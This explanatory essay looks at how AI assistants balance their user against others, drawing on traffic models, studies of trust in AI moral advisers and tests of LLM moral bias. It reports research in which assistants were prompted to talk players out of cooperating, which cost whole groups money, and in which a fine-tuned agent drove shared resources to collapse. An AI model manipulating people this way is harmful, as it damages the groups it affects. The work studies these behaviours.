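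The court's veto protects only innocent people whom the state would deliberately kill, so it doesn't apply to a vaccination programme, which isn't meant to kill anyone. No government could give the same veto to everyone whom a policy might kill, since that would rule out vaccines and most roads.

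## How should a machine weigh its user against everyone else?

A city can charge drivers for using a crowded road, but a navigation app can only recommend a route. Its designers have to decide whether it should recommend the route that is fastest for its user or the one that saves the most time for drivers overall. The designers of AI assistants face a similar decision, because an assistant that books, bargains or gives advice for one person often affects others.

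### Two roads to the same place

Suppose everyone in a town drives to the same place each morning and can take either of two roads. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes 15 minutes if a quarter of them do and an hour if they all do. The short road is never slower than the long one, so drivers who care only about their own journeys all take it, and each drives for an hour.

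If a share *x* takes the short road, the average journey in hours is

*x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1 = 1 − *x*(1 − *x*).

The average travel time falls to its lowest, 45 minutes, when *x* is 1/2 and half the drivers are on each road. The drivers on the short road take 30 minutes, and the others take an hour.

Nobody's journey is longer than before, but any driver on the long road could save almost half an hour by switching. An app that served only its own user would recommend the switch. If every app did the same, everyone would be back on the short road and the saving would disappear.

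Unlike the pot game, the town fails Dawes's second condition, because if every driver cooperated by taking the long road, they would all still spend an hour driving. Total driving time falls only if some drivers get a faster journey than others. An app could make this fair by having people take turns on the short road, so that everyone averages 45 minutes over time. A toll could also make it fair. If all drivers value their time equally, charging the equivalent of 30 minutes for the short road would split the traffic evenly and raise 15 minutes' worth of money per driver, which the city could pay back to everyone.

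An app can't force drivers to comply, but it achieves a lot even if only some of them do. The table shows what happens if the app asks half the drivers to take the long road.

| Share of those drivers who comply | Share of all drivers on the short road | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 45 minutes |
| 80% | 60% | 46 minutes |
| 50% | 75% | 49 minutes |
| 0% | 100% | 60 minutes |

If the app's designers know that only half of drivers comply, they can make it ask everyone to take the long road, and half will, which is the best split. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) applies this idea by estimating how likely drivers are to comply and adjusting the advice to match. In its calculations, average travel time was within 2% of what perfect compliance would achieve. The method may work less well if drivers realise the app is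 sending them the long way round for other people's benefit. *The Futility of Being Selfish* (2020) models drivers who leave their recommended routes to reduce their own costs, and shows that this can raise the total cost for everyone.

There is little evidence about how real drivers would respond to being sent on a slower route for the sake of others. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded the journeys of 17 drivers, mostly from Japan and the Philippines, and interviewed them. The drivers followed their navigation app when they were in a hurry, but many otherwise preferred routes they knew. They ignored recommendations that used unfamiliar roads, seemed unsuitable for driving or didn't match their experience. Navigation apps assume that drivers want the fastest route, so the study doesn't show how many people would accept a slower one to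 help others. But if drivers often reject advice meant to save them time, they are probably no more likely to follow advice that slows them down.

### Advising and taking over

An AI that acts for its users doesn't need them to follow its advice. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain over coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested offers, a coach commented on offers the player had drafted, and a delegate made offers by itself. Players could always decline the help.

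Of the participants, 44% liked the adviser best and only 19% the delegate, but the groups' total gains rose significantly only with the delegate. The AI's offers created more joint value than people's own offers in all three games, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions. Players who made their own offers gained 21.6% more when others delegated, so the delegates didn't profit at their expense.

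Both sides in the bargaining had to agree to every trade, so no one had to accept a loss. In the town with two roads, self-driving cars could keep half their users on the long road without asking them, which would take away the choice that the bargaining players had.

### Whose moral advice do people trust?

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In one, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom considered sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to redirect poisonous gas from a room with six patients to a room with one soldier. They gave their own view, then read advice from a human expert or an AI. The adviser either recommended the sacrifice for the greater good or said that killing people is wrong even when it has good consequences.

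People trusted an AI less than a human who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on the AI in future, and they put more blame on anyone who followed its advice.

Their trust also depended on the advice. When the death was a side effect of saving others, 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice themselves, and they trusted utilitarian advisers more than advisers who rejected it. When the death was the means of saving others, 42% favoured the sacrifice and 46% opposed it, and they trusted utilitarian advisers less. Much of this was trust in advisers who agreed with them. But after Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, people trusted the advisers who rejected the sacrifice more in both cases.

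Another study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about helping strangers. In one, a man must choose between giving his savings to a malaria charity and helping to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Only 22% of participants favoured the impartial option in these dilemmas, and participants had less trust in advisers who recommended it. Their disagreement with the advice accounted for the lower trust.

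In dilemmas about killing, people distrusted advisers who recommended a utilitarian sacrifice, even after the researchers controlled for whether people agreed with the advice. The advice reduced trust in a human more than in an AI, although people trust an AI less to begin with. The smaller loss may be because people expected utilitarian advice from the AI, since they were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did.

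In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues asked 2,508 people to choose a principle for an AI assistant that would affect their own results. The assistant could either raise a group's total the most or help its worst-off members. Some participants knew whether they would start in a good or a bad position, and others did not. Those who didn't know were more likely to choose helping the worst-off. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

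Greene and his colleagues had found that a veil of ignorance made people more willing to maximise the number of lives saved. The two results are compatible because everyone in a trolley case stands to lose the same thing, so nobody starts out worse off, whereas some members of the group in Weidinger's studies started with less.

### How language models answer the dilemmas

People already ask chatbots for moral advice. The preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) first compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models gave more altruistic answers than the people did in social dilemmas, and showed a stronger omission bias in moral dilemmas. A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency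 people did not share.

Those models are now old. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight others in *OMIT the Action*, though most of these are also old or small. The researchers asked about each of 218 situations in two ways. For example, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In one version, the friend is waiting to be told to do it. In the other, the friend will do it unless someone objects. A model that answers "no" to intervening in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second, so its answers consistently favour inaction rather than either outcome for the deer.

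The share of situations in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, chose to intervene both times in 23% of situations. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. In Llama 3.1, the share choosing inaction both times was 49% for the small version and 11% for the large one. The figures are higher than they would be for ordinary questions because Lee and colleagues selected situations on which different moral theories disagree. The eight models averaged about 30% on the selected situations and 12% on those left out.

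Newer models have related problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5. A consistent respondent who says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?". Every model showed some bias from the form of the question in every setting tested. The largest was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off, which had a pull towards "no" of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible. Most of that pull came from the word "no" itself, and the rest from the option's position on the page.

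GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias on this test when its reasoning was off. But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favoured whichever label meant yes, with a bias of 0.42. Models expressed more consistent views when they rated each option on a scale or explained their decision in their own words. So a developer can measure a model's preferences, but not by asking one yes-or-no question.

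Language models' answers to the trolley cases look much like people's. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. All five permitted turning the trolley in the Switch case. They disagreed on 21 scenarios, including variants of the Footbridge case. Enabling a reasoning mode changed between 1% and 9% of each model's verdicts. As Madur points out, the models may be repeating a familiar answer, since these cases appear in many textbooks and articles.

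The wording matters more in the Footbridge case. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on both cases. All four answered yes at least 97% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever in the Switch case was morally permissible. The table shows how often they approved of pushing the man.

| Model | "Should I push?", with the story told in full | "Is it morally permissible to push?" |
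|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 43% | 9% |

Even with the same question and the same version of the model, GPT-4o's answers favoured pulling the lever 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later. The advice a user gets from a chatbot about whether to impose a loss on someone may therefore depend on accidents of phrasing or timing.

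### Many agents sharing one resource

An assistant's effect on other people also depends on how many other assistants there are. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that slows down for everyone if too many assistants send requests. AI crawlers collecting training data have already taken some small code-hosting sites offline by accident.

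Willis and colleagues told three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to be either selfish or collective. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. This produced 9,216 strategies for three games, each lasting 20 rounds. The public goods game works like the pot game, with contributions doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, players receive a shared benefit only if at least half of them contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that can run out.

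The researchers then simulated 512 users, who tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Efficiency is 0% for the worst total the players could reach and 100% for the best.

| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Users with a collective assistant, groups of 4 | Users with a collective assistant, groups of 64 |
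|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The collapse in the public goods game occurs partly because contributors lose more in larger groups. Someone who puts in 10 gets 5 back in a group of four but only about 0.3 in a group of 64, so the net loss almost doubles. When groups are small, a few may also consist entirely of cooperators, who then do well enough for others to copy them.

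The collective instruction didn't always produce efficient results. When 64 Gemini strategies, all generated from that instruction, played the common resource game, they reached only half the possible efficiency. In the collective risk game, collective strategies often contributed more than the group needed. The agents could not communicate or build reputations, which are two of the main ways people sustain cooperation, so the results are most relevant to anonymous agents that never negotiate.

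A single bad agent can be enough to make a group exhaust a shared resource. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a Qwen model on invented documents about how people use AI. Some copies read that users mostly want to help others, and some read that users mostly want to exploit others. When one copy from the second group joined four agents that otherwise managed a shared resource sustainably, all 15 groups exhausted the resource. With a copy from the first group, 14 of 15 groups sustained it.

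### Assistants that talk people into cooperating, or out of it

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested how assistants affect people's own choices. They recruited 1,283 participants to play five rounds of a game, usually in groups of five. In each round, everyone received 10 tokens and decided how many to contribute to preventing a flood. The group needed an average of 6 tokens per player. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose the tokens they had kept, which were worth real money.

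Some participants chose alone, while others made an initial choice, chatted with an AI for at least 30 seconds and then made a final choice. The AI was told to encourage either larger or smaller contributions. In the personalised versions, it adapted its arguments to whether a questionnaire had classed the player as cooperative or individualistic.

| Assistant | Rounds in which the group reached its target | Average contribution | Average bonus |
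|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 of 5 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Cooperative | 4.29 of 5 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative, personalised | 4.20 of 5 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish | 2.54 of 5 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish, personalised | 2.04 of 5 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The selfish assistants left people with less money than having no assistant. A player might have gained if only their assistant had recommended smaller contributions, but everyone in a group had the same kind of assistant, so the flood came more often.

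The cooperative assistants' effect faded after the first round, while the selfish assistants' effect lasted throughout the game. Møller and colleagues worry that selfishness may be easier to establish than cooperation. The design of the game may explain some of the difference. Groups without an assistant already reached the target in three quarters of rounds, so they had more room to get worse than to improve. Their average contribution was only just above the 6 tokens they needed, so a small drop could make them miss the target. The selfish assistants also asked for bigger changes, usually 2 or 3 tokens fewer, while the cooperative assistants asked for about 1 token more.

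### An AI that can only cooperate

One way to prevent selfish behaviour is to build an AI that can't defect. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) use a mathematical model to study whether people would keep choosing such an AI.

In an example of the model with invented payoffs, two people who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. *Conditional cooperators* also value mutual cooperation itself, which adds 3 to their payoff. They would rather cooperate with a cooperator, which is worth 6 to them, than take advantage of one for 5. But they can't tell who is selfish, so they cooperate only if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to do the same. If only 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets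 1.

Now everyone chooses between an AI that can only cooperate and one that can cooperate or defect, and each side can see which AI the other has chosen. Selfish people choose the unrestricted AI. The cooperation-only AI attracts conditional cooperators because others like them will cooperate when they see it, but its users get nothing when they meet a selfish person. In equilibrium, 70% of conditional cooperators choose it. The average payoff across the population rises from 1 to about 1.8, but selfish people average about 2.1 and conditional cooperators only about 1.3.

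Ao and Wu assume that the type of person who earns more becomes more common over time. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, and the cooperation-only AI becomes less useful to those who remain. In the example, nobody chooses the AI once conditional cooperators have fallen to about 17% of the population. Everyone then earns 1 again, but the population is less cooperative than at the start.

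The result changes if people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unrestricted. In one equilibrium, both types then choose the cooperation-only AI and earn the same, so conditional cooperators no longer decline, but selfish people still do better in other equilibria. The model contains no data, and people's preferences may change far more slowly than software. Its practical lesson is that users of a restricted AI need some protection from everyone else.

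### Four rules for an assistant

Suppose an assistant is arranging a holiday rota for its user, who has two colleagues, Ann and Ben. The table shows how much each person would gain or lose under four possible rotas.

| Rota | User | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −8 | 0 | +2 |
| B | +7 | −4 | 0 | +3 |
| C | −2 | +6 | +6 | +10 |
| D | +2 | +2 | +2 | +6 |

An assistant picks rota B if it serves its user without letting anyone else lose more than 5. It picks C if it maximises the total, and D if it protects the worst-off. If users can choose for themselves under a common rule that nobody may lose more than 5, this user can choose B, C or D.

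Maximising the total has the clearest justification if everyone's welfare counts equally, but it is hard to put into practice. The assistant mostly hears from its own user and has to guess what Ann and Ben would lose. If all three know that it adds up gains and losses, each has a reason to exaggerate their own. Its user is also worse off under rota C and may switch to a more loyal assistant, much as car buyers prefer cars that protect their passengers. Letting a model decide when to sacrifice someone's interests is also risky if its answer changes with the wording of the question.

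Protecting the worst-off matches what people chose in Weidinger's studies, but it can greatly reduce the total gain. Choosing rota D, for example, gives up 4 of the 10 that C would gain. The rule also sometimes gives no reason to prefer one option over another. In the town with two roads, the longest journey is an hour however the traffic divides, so on any single day an average of 45 minutes ranks no higher than one of 60. The rule works better over many days, when it favours taking turns.

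Serving the user within limits is easier to explain and check. However, a limit on each person's loss doesn't prevent losses that are tiny individually but large in total. One more car on the short road delays every other driver by a fraction of a second, so an assistant that followed the limit would send its user there every time.

Letting users choose doesn't solve this problem either. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, users could choose a collective assistant, but in large groups most abandoned it. Common rules have to restrict use of the shared resource itself, for example with a quota of requests per user or a toll on the short road. Within such rules, an assistant can be loyal to its user without making everyone worse off. Combining common rules with loyal assistants seems the most workable approach for everyday use, though somebody still has to set the quota, and those who lose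 by it will have the same complaints as the losers under any other policy.

### What developers' rules say

The main developers' published rules come closest to telling models to serve the user within limits. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among the company's goals. It acknowledges that these goals can conflict and tells models to handle this through a *chain of command*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this chain ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. It also says that models acting on a user's behalf should control their side effects carefully. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* calls the chain of command deontological because it consists of rules and ranks rather than a calculation of the best outcome.

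Ao and Wu compare other developers' rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has "hard constraints" that nobody can change and other behaviours that businesses and users can adjust. Google lets developers set how strictly its Gemini models filter harassment, hate speech and other harmful content, but always blocks certain core harms. xAI's policy puts more emphasis on user control, within legal and safety limits.

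These rules protect other people mainly by forbidding particular harms. They would stop an assistant from helping its user to injure Ann, but they don't settle whether it should argue for rota B or rota D. They also offer little protection against harm that builds up from many small acts. A crawler's request for one page does almost no damage, so a rule against serious harm wouldn't prevent it. The website's owner can limit how many requests each crawler makes. Otherwise, the owner has to rely on developers agreeing to a limit that binds them all.
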